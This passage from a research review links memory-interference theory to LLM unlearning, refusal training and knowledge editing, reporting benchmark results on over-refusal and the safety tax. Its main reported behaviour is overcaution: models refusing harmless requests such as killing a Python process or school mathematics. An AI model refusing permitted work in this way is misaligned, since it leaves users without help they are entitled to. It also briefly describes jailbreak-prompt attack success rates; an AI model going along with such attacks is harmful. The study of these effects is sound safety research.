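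For unlearning, the evidence is less direct. Xu and colleagues' method skips parts of a request that repeat earlier ones. Without this filter, its retained-knowledge score on Llama-3-8B after 300 requests was 0.63 instead of 0.71. Overlap between requests could plausibly explain the difference, but the filter also reduces the total unlearning, which could help on its own. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses projections based on a first-order condition to limit interference between updates. Adding the projections preserved more general performance on TOFU and RWKU without weakening forgetting. This supports the idea that overlap matters, although the overlap here is between updates rather than topics.

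None of these studies includes a test like Wickens's change of category. An experimenter could make a long run of edits about viruses, then one about medieval law, and compare that last edit with the same edit made to a fresh model. If the law edit worked equally well in both models, the trouble with the virus edits would have come from their similarity. If the law edit also failed after the virus edits, general damage to the model would be the more likely cause.

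### Erased or only out of reach

In people, release from proactive interference can show that a forgotten item was still in memory, as it did with the indoor games. Bergström had similarly argued from his card sorting that old associations persist and interfere. Spontaneous recovery suggests that items forgotten through retroactive interference also remain in memory.

Knowledge that a model appears to have unlearned often remains recoverable, as Xu and colleagues also note. This makes the first prediction possible, because an old answer can't intrude if nothing of it is left. But recoverability doesn't show that the old answer is competing with a new one, since the weights may just be close to their earlier values.

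The same uncertainty applies to collateral damage. When a model scores no better than guessing on related knowledge after an update, that knowledge may be only partly gone. Someone who asks an ordinary virology question gets a poor answer either way, but a developer who takes low scores as proof that the dangerous biology and the ordinary virology are gone could be wrong about both.

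## Refusal training and the harmless requests it blocks

Before refusal training, a language model has an informative answer to most questions, including dangerous ones. Refusal training attaches a single new response, some version of "I can't help with that", to many of those questions. In the notation of the memory experiments, the model has learned A1-B1, A2-B2 and A3-B3, and then learns A1-R, A2-R and A3-R. None of the following studies describes refusal this way, so the predictions rest on analogy.

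On Osgood's surface, how refusal training affects an untrained request with a similar cue depends on that request's correct response. Suppose developers train a model to refuse questions about how to kill a person. "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program, has a similar cue but a different correct response, so the model should tend to refuse it by mistake. A new question about murder has a similar cue and the same correct response, so the model should refuse it more readily even though it wasn't in the training set. Over-refusal and protection against unseen harmful requests would then both result from refusal spreading to similar cues. Training the model to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones should reduce over-refusal but also somewhat weaken refusal of those harmful requests.

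### Requests that only sound harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first test built for this problem. It contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance, and 200 unsafe contrasts made by changing safe questions as little as possible. The table gives the share of safe questions that two models refused outright, for some of the ten kinds. Llama 2 appears with and without its original system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message.

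| Kind of safe question | Example | Llama 2, with system prompt | Llama 2, without | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful phrase in a safe context | building a weapon in Minecraft | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| Private details of fictional people | James Bond's social security number | 44% | 16% | 52% |
| Harmful verb, safe target | gutting a fish | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| Word with two meanings | buying a can of coke | 28% | 8% | 0% |
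| Figure of speech | making someone explode with laughter | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Public facts about public figures | Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| All ten kinds | | 38% | 14% | 6.4% |

With its system prompt, Llama 2 partly refused another 21.6 percent, often by warning against harm before answering. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words and phrases. The questions in the top row fit the prediction because they keep a whole harmful phrase and add a few words that make it safe. But the researchers didn't measure overlap, and shared form can't explain every result. Asking for a queen's date of birth has much the same form as asking for a private person's, yet Llama 2 usually answered such questions about public figures. This may be because its earlier training contained many answered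 questions about them.

The unsafe contrast questions matter because a model can avoid over-refusal by answering everything. An unmoderated Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions but complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions.

By 2024, Llama-3-70b could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of test prompts for *OR-Bench*. A language model produced harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each one as five safe variants. Three other models then voted on whether each variant was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 safe prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent of the full set of safe prompts, and an early GPT-3.5 refused 49 percent.

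Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). This correlation would arise if refusal spread from harmful requests to similar harmless ones. It would also arise if models ranked requests by danger in roughly the same order, but some developers made their models more cautious than others did. Newer models generally refused fewer safe prompts, though later versions of GPT-3.5 also refused fewer harmful ones.

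The hard subset can't be used to estimate how often models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use, because it contains only prompts that at least three leading models refused. Some of those prompts may also be harmful ones that were mislabeled as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10 percent of the variants were harmful before the vote, about 1.8 percent of those that passed would be harmful. That share would be higher in the hard subset, because models should refuse harmful prompts.

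### Current rates

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six current leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 5,914 harmless prompts, mostly from published over-refusal tests, and found that the models rarely refused prompts from the older tests.

Developers' own figures are similar. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports 2025 refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5, 0.13 percent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, which is where a spread from harmful requests should put them. In its September 2026 system card, a published account of a model's tests, Anthropic gives these rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages:

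| Model | Through the programming interface, no system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

These are individual questions that Anthropic chose, and specialized work can give very different results. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. Each task had three versions that differed only in the target protein, for example an ordinary human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. Over all 141 prompts, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

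A high refusal rate didn't mean that a model was good at telling high-risk versions from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with a score that is 1 when a model refuses every high-risk version and no harmless one, and 0 when it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65 percent lower than its predecessors', and it refused no more of the high-risk versions than they did.

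The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere, and 99.8 percent of those refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the cause lies more in the route to the model than in its weights. One such cause is classifiers, separate programs that screen requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from deeplearning.ai, describes one group of outside testers who saw Fable 5 hand about 8 percent of its tasks to an older model, and another who recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because safeguards against hacking interrupted tasks that didn't involve hacking.

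Interference theory does not apply when a filter blocks a harmless request, because the block does not result from anything the model learned. To reduce such blocks, a developer has to adjust the filter rather than retrain the model.

### What makes a harmless request likely to fail

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested directly whether similarity to the training requests predicts refusal. They took harmful requests from the training data and had GPT-4o remove only what made each one harmful. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from it. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request at three levels of change. Level 1 changed only the wording, level 2 could drop one element, and level 3 could drop several.

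The researchers then trained models to refuse the original harmful requests, giving ordinary helpful examples four fifths of the weight in training. The table shows how often the models refused the harmless versions before and after this training.

| Harmless version | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the training request | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
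| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that refused few requests to begin with, and the two models received slightly different training. Refusals fell as the requests became less similar, as predicted, but for Llama 2 part of this decline existed before training. Subtracting the starting rates leaves increases of 45, 50, 47 and 29 points, so training had about the same effect until the rewriting had removed several elements. Changing only the words made almost no difference in either model, which suggests that the refusals depended on more than particular words.

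Xue and colleagues also looked at ordinary dialogue questions that a fine-tuned Llama 2 refused. In the model's internal representation, the refused questions were closer than the answered ones to the harmless versions of the training requests. But training itself may have moved the refused questions closer, so the comparison doesn't establish that they were closer before training.

The kind of help requested predicts refusal better than the topic does. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, which removed the refusal in 263 cases. The instruction format also matters. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models judging whether texts were offensive refused more often when the prompt did not require them to choose an answer. Under that condition, Llama-2-13B refused 74 percent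 of the time and Llama-3-8B 55 percent. The prompt's wording hardly affected refusals when the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another.

### Training on near misses

If refusal spreads to harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, harmless examples that resemble harmful requests should do more to stop it than general helpful examples. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, with 248 harmless examples based on the harmful training requests. The table shows refusal rates for the uncensored Llama 3 under two training methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

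| Test | Before | Supervised, general | Supervised, near misses | Reinforcement, general | Reinforcement, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| General dialogue | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

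Near misses reduced but didn't eliminate over-refusal on every test where some remained after training with general examples, even though there was only about one near miss for every 90 general examples. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but in this table that happens only for general dialogue after reinforcement learning.

The columns for general examples also show how far refusal spread. After reinforcement learning, the model refused the borderline requests and almost nothing else, as the theory predicts. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused nearly all school mathematics, more often than it refused general dialogue. Xue and colleagues suggest that database commands such as "drop" and "inject" sound dangerous, but that doesn't explain why the model refused arithmetic. The reinforcement method penalizes departures from the original model's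 outputs, which may have kept the change local. Unlearning methods also differed in whether their effects stayed local.

As predicted, training with near misses also left the model answering more harmful requests than training with general examples did. On SorryBench, a test of harmful requests, the model answered 8.0 percent after supervised training with near misses and 1.4 percent after supervised training with general examples. With reinforcement learning, it answered 25.3 percent and 8.2 percent, respectively.

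Another comparison supports the claim that closeness matters most. Xue and colleagues built the harmless training examples from the level 2 and level 3 rewrites instead. Refusals of general dialogue rose from 21.1 percent to 54.6 and 60.3 percent, respectively, while answers to harmful requests fell from 8.0 percent to 3.5 and 4.2 percent. Dropping one element from the examples lost most of the benefit. All these figures come from keyword matching, which can miss a polite evasion or count an apology as a refusal.

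Osgood's surface implies this trade-off between the two errors, but both can fall together if a model learns which detail separates the harmful version of a request from the harmless one. That seems to have happened over successive generations of models. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests along with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. The trade-off still appeared in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Sonnet 5, however. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

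### Protection that spreads to unseen requests

Developers can't train on every harmful request, so they need refusal to generalize to requests the model wasn't trained on. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured this generalization in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. They split 200 harmful requests evenly between training and testing, mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations, and compared refusal training with several kinds of unlearning. Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines an NPO-style loss on harmful answers with training to refuse. Circuit Breaker, an earlier method, pushes the model's activations on harmful answers away from their original direction.

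The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success is the share of attempts that got a harmful answer to one of the 100 unseen requests. The attempts used hand-written prompts designed to get around refusals.

| Training | Attack success, unseen requests | XSTest safe questions refused | Perplexity of unseen harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 67.8% | 4.0% | 1.71 |
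| Refusal training | 54.3% | 4.4% | 1.74 |
| RMU | 0.5% | 11.6% | 33,700 |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 5.2% | 1,760,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 29.6% | 589,000 |

On a Mistral model, Safe Unlearning lowered attack success from 74.2 to 1.7 percent. The starting figure may be somewhat high, because training on ordinary conversations can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread of unlearning to the relatedness of harmful answers. Answers to different harmful questions share steps and stock phrases, and the model represents them in a cluster apart from harmless answers. Refusal training acts on the questions instead. It carried over to some unseen harmful questions because plainly worded ones also cluster together. The attack prompts moved the questions out of that cluster, while the answers stayed much the same. In terms of the gradient rule, refusal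 training spreads through similar cues, whereas unlearning can also spread through similar answers.

Refusal can spread to more harmful questions without spreading equally to harmless ones. After Safe Unlearning, Llama refused 29.6 percent of XSTest's safe questions, but Mistral refused only 7.2 percent, up from 2.8. Circuit Breaker gave Llama nearly the same protection with hardly any extra over-refusal. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal spreads only according to how similar two questions are, because methods that protected equally well should then have blocked harmless questions equally often.

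After Safe Unlearning, the most successful automated attack still worked on 15 percent of unseen requests with Llama and 26 percent with Mistral. Failures were common when the harm in an answer didn't come from a fixed body of knowledge. For example, someone can fabricate a persuasive falsehood about a historical atrocity in many ways, and removing a few examples leaves most of those ways open. The method also struggled with subtle bias and with requests whose harm depends on context or policy.

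### Lower scores in reasoning

Safety training can also lower performance on tasks unrelated to harm, an effect researchers call the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on human preferences.

The largest published losses occurred in models that write out long reasoning before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training the s1.1-32B model on direct refusals reduced its average reasoning accuracy by 30.91 percent. Training it on SafeChain, a dataset whose safe responses include reasoning, reduced accuracy by only 7.09 percent, although direct refusals made the model safer. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, direct refusals lowered the accuracy of two other models by about 15 points each.

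*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes that these losses come from a mismatch in style. Most safety datasets contain reasoning written by another model or a person, and training on it pulls the model away from its usual way of reasoning. Similarity of topic doesn't explain the losses, because science problems have little in common with harmful requests. When the researchers rewrote the safety data to resemble the target model's own output, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 percent higher than with ordinary training on the direct-refusal data and 21.2 percent higher on another dataset, while safety stayed about the same. Larger mismatches were also associated with larger losses.

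The survey's definition of the tax as an inevitable sacrifice is too strong given these results. Zhang and colleagues' experiments also count against it. After Safe Unlearning, Llama's MMLU accuracy was 67.4 percent, compared with 67.8 percent after training on ordinary conversations alone, and its score for open-ended conversation was slightly higher. But those tests don't require long chains of reasoning, so a loss in that kind of reasoning could have gone unnoticed.

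*SAVeR²* (2026) measures the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. Its method trains with rewards that a program can check, to try to avoid any drop. This measure has no control group, as a memory experiment would, so it can't separate the effect of safety training from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of harmless text in an unfamiliar style might also reduce reasoning performance.

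### Lost answers and withheld answers

Refusals can also lower scores. The Llama model that refused 95.8 percent of school mathematics would have scored close to zero on the test even if it could still solve every problem. *GPT 6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that refusals make a model look less capable than it is. In its tests of dangerous capability, OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on what the model can do.

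If a model is withholding an answer it still has, it should be able to give that answer under different conditions without any change to its weights. Many over-refusals meet this test. Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's outright refusals on XSTest from 38 to 14 percent. Jordan found between 9 and 144 prompts per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, even though the wording was identical. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as high risk. Other users can still get the answers it withholds from those users.

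Perplexity can be measured without having the model generate an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, refusal training left the perplexity of harmful answers almost unchanged, at 1.74 compared with 1.71, so those answers remained highly predictable to the model. Safe Unlearning raised it to tens of thousands or more, which is stronger evidence of lost knowledge but doesn't prove that the underlying facts were gone. Common openings such as "Here's a plan" had also become improbable after harmful questions, while the opening of an answer about Japanese business etiquette kept its probability of about 0.93. Llama still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as how a city's water supply works. Safe Unlearning may mainly have cut the connection between harmful questions and harmful answers.

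Interference theory explains failures of recall, such as when someone asked for NORTH says DAMP instead. A person who declines to reveal a password hasn't forgotten it. Response competition is the part of the theory closest to refusal, because it leaves the old answer intact behind a stronger one. But work that Jordan cites found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, separately from the model's representation of whether a request is harmful. That resembles a switch for all answers more than competition between the refusal and each answer.

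The "I don't know" training that Chang and Lee tested is harder to classify, because their scores would fall whether the model had lost the answers or had only learned to say "I don't know". An experimenter could distinguish these by supplying the first few words of the correct answer, so that the response can't start with a refusal, and measuring the probability of the rest. If that probability is as high as it was before training, the model still has the answer and has only learned not to give it.

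## Forecasting damage before the update is made

A developer who wants to compare several forget sets normally has to run the unlearning for each one and then measure the damage. Forecasting the damage would take less compute and would test interference theory harder than explaining results afterward. Published forecasts use some quantities that are close to ones psychologists have studied.

### A forecast from the text alone

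Su and colleagues built their forecast, PreUnlearn, specifically for unlearning. They used a small embedding model to sort Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They removed each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own outputs. The table shows the average results for Llama with gradient ascent.

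| Passages tested | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy on questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% → 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9% → 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0% → 56.2% | 2.9 |

(The perplexity ratios in the accuracy check itself were slightly lower.)

The order was the same in every setting, but the size of the damage depended heavily on the algorithm. In Qwen, gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set almost 13-fold, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it by 5 to 65 percent across the two models. Accuracy drops on the same topic and on other topics differed by only 0.7 points. A forecast could therefore predict perplexity well but predict poorly which answers a model will lose.

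The quantity that PreUnlearn predicts is a damage ratio:

damage ratio = ln(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / ln(perplexity ratio on the forget set).

A value of 0 means that the evaluation set was undamaged, and 1 means that it was damaged as much as the forget set. The averages in the table give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics, so gradient ascent was far from selective. Dividing by the effect on the forget set removes much of the difference in strength between algorithms. The forecast therefore covers where damage will fall relative to the forget set, but not how large it will be.

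Su and colleagues calculated 80 features for each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, using the texts and their embeddings. Some features describe one set, such as the length of its passages or how similar the passages are to each other. Others compare the two sets, such as the distance between their average passage embeddings. The forecast uses no gradients and no measurements from the unlearned model.

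The researchers trained three kinds of regression model on 90 forget sets from nine topics, leaving out one topic at a time and predicting the damage from its forget sets. They also tested the forecasts on a tenth topic not used in training. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Its middle column uses the regression model that did best on the first nine topics, since a developer would have to choose one before seeing the new results.

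| Model and algorithm | Nine topics, each left out in turn | Tenth topic, model chosen beforehand | Tenth topic, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

On the new topic, the forecasts remain accurate for UNDIAL but explain only about half of the variation for gradient ascent and NPO, although a single extra topic is a small test. The savings are also limited, because the predictor must be trained on dozens of completed unlearning runs, and Su and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each combination of model and algorithm. Forecasting would be most useful to someone who expects many unlearning requests and keeps the same model and method.

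The distance between the two centers was the strongest predictor, and damage fell as distance grew. Forget sets whose passages closely resembled each other also did more damage. Su and colleagues repeated the test on Llama without the other features to see how much the centers could predict on their own. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and observed damage, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

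| Algorithm | Centers only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.426 | 0.541 |
| NPO | 0.353 | 0.557 |
| UNDIAL | 0.597 | 0.591 |

Elsewhere, the paper reports much higher correlations. With topics left out in the same way, the best forecast reaches 0.93 for gradient ascent and between 0.86 and 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models. The paper doesn't explain why these figures differ from the 0.541 and 0.591 in its comparison. The R² of 0.82 for Llama with gradient ascent fits the higher figure better, since it requires an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90. The lower figures may come from ranking evaluation sets separately for each forget set, and the higher ones from pooling all the pairs, but this is a guess. The comparison between the two columns is still informative if both use the same calculation.

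### Overlap inside the model

PreUnlearn measures distance with a separate embedding model, which may organize knowledge differently from the model that will change. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured overlap inside the model to be edited. Their method, CLaRE, runs a prompt such as "The capital of Denmark is" through the model and records the activations at the end of the subject's name, "Denmark". It uses a layer about a third of the way through the model, the last of the layers where earlier experiments had located factual knowledge. The overlap between two facts is the cosine similarity of their activations.

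In terms of the memory experiments, this measures cue overlap, though Baser and colleagues don't describe it that way. The models they tested process text from left to right, so activations at "Denmark" reflect the subject and the earlier words "the capital of", but not the answer.

Their baseline was GradSim, from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). GradSim is the cosine between the gradients of two facts, so it depends on the answers as well as the cues. Baser and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one as a control, and applied five editing methods. They correlated each overlap score with two measures of change in the control fact: the change in the log-probability of its original answer and the total shift in the model's output scores. The ranges below cover the five methods.

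| Model | Answer probability, CLaRE | Answer probability, GradSim | Output shift, CLaRE | Output shift, GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama 3 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison, by 62 percent on average, and took about a third of the time because it needs no gradients. But the correlations probably overstate how well it would do on ordinary facts. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of output shifts after a trial edit, whereas most pairs in their full collection have moderate overlap and would probably change little. They also report conflicting correlations with output shift for Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit, 0.88 in the main comparison and 0.65 in a layer-by-layer analysis that they describe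 as using the same pairs. Even the lower figure is well above GradSim's 0.44.

GradSim is also an awkward baseline because it can be positive or negative, while both measures of change count a large shift in either direction as disturbance. A strongly negative GradSim value could therefore mean a large change too. It uses the gradient of the edited fact's old answer, although the edit trains the model toward a new one. Baser and colleagues did not compare CLaRE with a simple measure of shared wording, so it is unclear how much of CLaRE's success comes from prompts with the same form.

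Qin and colleagues designed GradSim to predict desirable changes. For facts that should change with an edit, it correlated at up to 0.85 with how well they changed, but they found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models tended to answer "Syria" even when asked which country he was *not* a citizen of, or what language he spoke. These errors look like intrusions of the new answer, and gradients for "Syria" were closer to the edited fact's gradient than gradients for the correct language were.

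### Clusters of entangled facts

Baser and colleagues used CLaRE to map the overlap among 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. They linked two facts if their overlap was above 0.7, because edits had changed control facts little below that level and increasingly sharply above it. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9 percent of its links joined facts about different subjects. A developer who checked only other facts about the edited subject would miss most of these links.

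The best-connected facts differ from model to model. In GPT-J they are mostly about film stars and singers, and Kate Winslet's citizenship has links to 1,257 other facts. In Llama 3 they are mostly about countries, and the most connected, Poland's head of government, has only 89 links. Each link is a high overlap score between two facts, not an answer that changed after an edit, although Baser and colleagues write that each of these facts "affects" the others.

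High overlap doesn't guarantee damage. In GPT2-XL, changing Denmark's capital to London hardly affected the probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital, although the two facts had an overlap of 0.88. Baser and colleagues give five other examples of what they call minimal effects, but some are not so small. In Llama 3, an edit to Germany's official language changed the log-probability of Poland's by 1.43, so the probability rose or fell about fourfold if they used natural logarithms.

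### Changing cue overlap directly

Both PreUnlearn and CLaRE rely on correlations across existing texts or facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, varied the overlap directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented places and their countries, then tested it on facts it already knew before the training. Some of the places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two further sets mixed the two styles. The table shows how similar each kind of name was to real cities before training, and how far accuracy on the old facts fell after the model learned 10,000 new ones.

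| Kind of name | Cosine with real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the loss was 39 points with name-like places and no more than 4 with random codes. The number of facts therefore mattered much less when the cues were unlike the old ones. In the human experiments, too, new pairs with unrelated cues caused relatively little forgetting. Random codes may also be easier to tell apart, so overlap with old cues may not be the only difference.

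Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that pairs a key, its representation of a subject, with a direction for the answer. When the model learns a new fact with key k_new and answer a, the score of any answer y to an old question with key k_old changes by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the directions for the two answers, and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The model loses the old fact when a rival answer becomes more probable than the original one. The formula has the same form as Osgood's surface.

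The typical size of the disturbance from many new facts depends on S, the sum of the squared key overlaps. Ten thousand new facts with an overlap of 0.1 and 400 with an overlap of 0.5 both give an S of 100. This dependence on S agrees with the squared-overlap formula that Dolgova and Stich derived for unlearning in a linear model. But the chance of losing a fact also depends on its margin, the correct answer's lead in score over its nearest rival. If the disturbance follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and only one rival matters, the correct answer has a 16 percent chance of falling behind when its margin is 1 and about a 2 percent chance when its margin is 2.

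A forecast that uses only key overlap would treat those two answers as equally safe. Practice probably increases the margin, so including practice, a variable from memory research, could improve on a forecast based on geometry alone. But Kaplan and colleagues' main experiments varied overlap and the number of facts, and did not test the effect of the margin separately.

### Which interference variables the forecasts include

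Another forecast uses the strength of earlier learning instead of distance. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning that joy is most often associated with the color vermilion, a model also began to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. Of eight measurements taken before training, the probability the model gave the keyword (here, "vermilion") in its new context predicted this spread most reliably. The keyword spread mainly when that probability was below about one in a thousand.

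In interference theory, a low probability means that the model has had little practice giving that answer to that cue and that other answers are stronger, so learning it takes a larger change. The new answer then intrudes mostly on questions that call for the same kind of answer, and much less on questions about jobs or countries. An earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), describes the same kind of intrusion, in which the number 79 spread from the date of the first mammals to their running speed. Randomly jumbled facts spread much less than facts that contradicted the model's knowledge, so surprise alone may not be enough to cause intrusion.

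The table matches these measures with the variables from memory research. The matches are analogies, and none of the studies presents its measure as a test of interference theory.

| Variable | Closest measure taken before an update | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Cue overlap | CLaRE's score, Kaplan and colleagues' key overlap | whether either predicts damage from unlearning |
| Answer overlap | part of GradSim and of Kaplan and colleagues' formula | its effect when cue overlap stays the same |
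| Fan | the number of links in CLaRE's graph | the number of facts about a cue, at equal practice |
| Practice | the margin, Sun and colleagues' keyword probability | whether practice of a neighboring fact improves a forecast |
| Order | none | whether earlier updates change which neighbors suffer |

Fan is the easiest of these measures to misread. Anderson counted the facts attached to one concept, whereas CLaRE's graph links a fact to similar cues throughout the model. Huang and colleagues measure crowding by how tightly the facts around an edit cluster, not by how many there are. The studies of popular facts don't measure fan alone either, because they didn't separate it from practice.

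Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on how differences between answers affect updates. Among facts that should change together, those moderately close to the edited fact tended to update more successfully, but very close facts could update less well when they needed different answers. This fits the idea that similar cues interfere with each other when their answers differ. But Huang and colleagues measured the difference between answers only to help explain this pattern, and didn't use it to sort the edits.

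The available evidence on practice and order concerns the target. In models that handle images as well as text, *PULSE* (2025) found that removing knowledge acquired by fine-tuning reduced general ability by at most about 10 percent, while removing knowledge from the original training reduced it by over 90 percent. The knowledge from the original training had probably received more practice, but it was also learned earlier and from different data, so the comparison can't separate these causes. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes a cleaner design, in which models learn invented biographies that appear more or less often in training and then unlearn some of them. The same design could test the effect of practice on the target's neighbors if an experimenter varied how often the neighbors' biographies appeared.

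Two other measures can indicate that unlearning will be difficult or harmful, but they don't identify which neighbors are at risk. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) scores how hard an example will be to unlearn by comparing the model components behind it with those behind known easy and hard examples. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition under which no small step can achieve the required forgetting without harming retained performance. In the extreme case where the forget and retain sets are identical, harm is unavoidable.

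### Is geometry enough?

There is a good case that a developer needs only the geometry to forecast damage. CLaRE uses no information about answers, fan or practice, yet it ranks disturbed facts well. Kaplan and colleagues changed the overlap of the cues and forgetting followed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. For UNDIAL, adding the other features to the centers of the two sets did not improve the forecasts. Geometry can also be more precise than interference theory. Osgood had to ask judges how similar two words were, while a researcher can calculate the overlap of two cues from the model's own activations. On this view, interference theory was right that similarity matters, but the rest of the theory is unnecessary for forecasting now that overlap can be measured.

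Adding the other features raised the forecasts' rank correlations by 0.12 for gradient ascent and 0.20 for NPO. This shows only that the distance between centers is not enough on its own. It is not evidence for fan or practice, because the added features describe things like passage length and variety of vocabulary.

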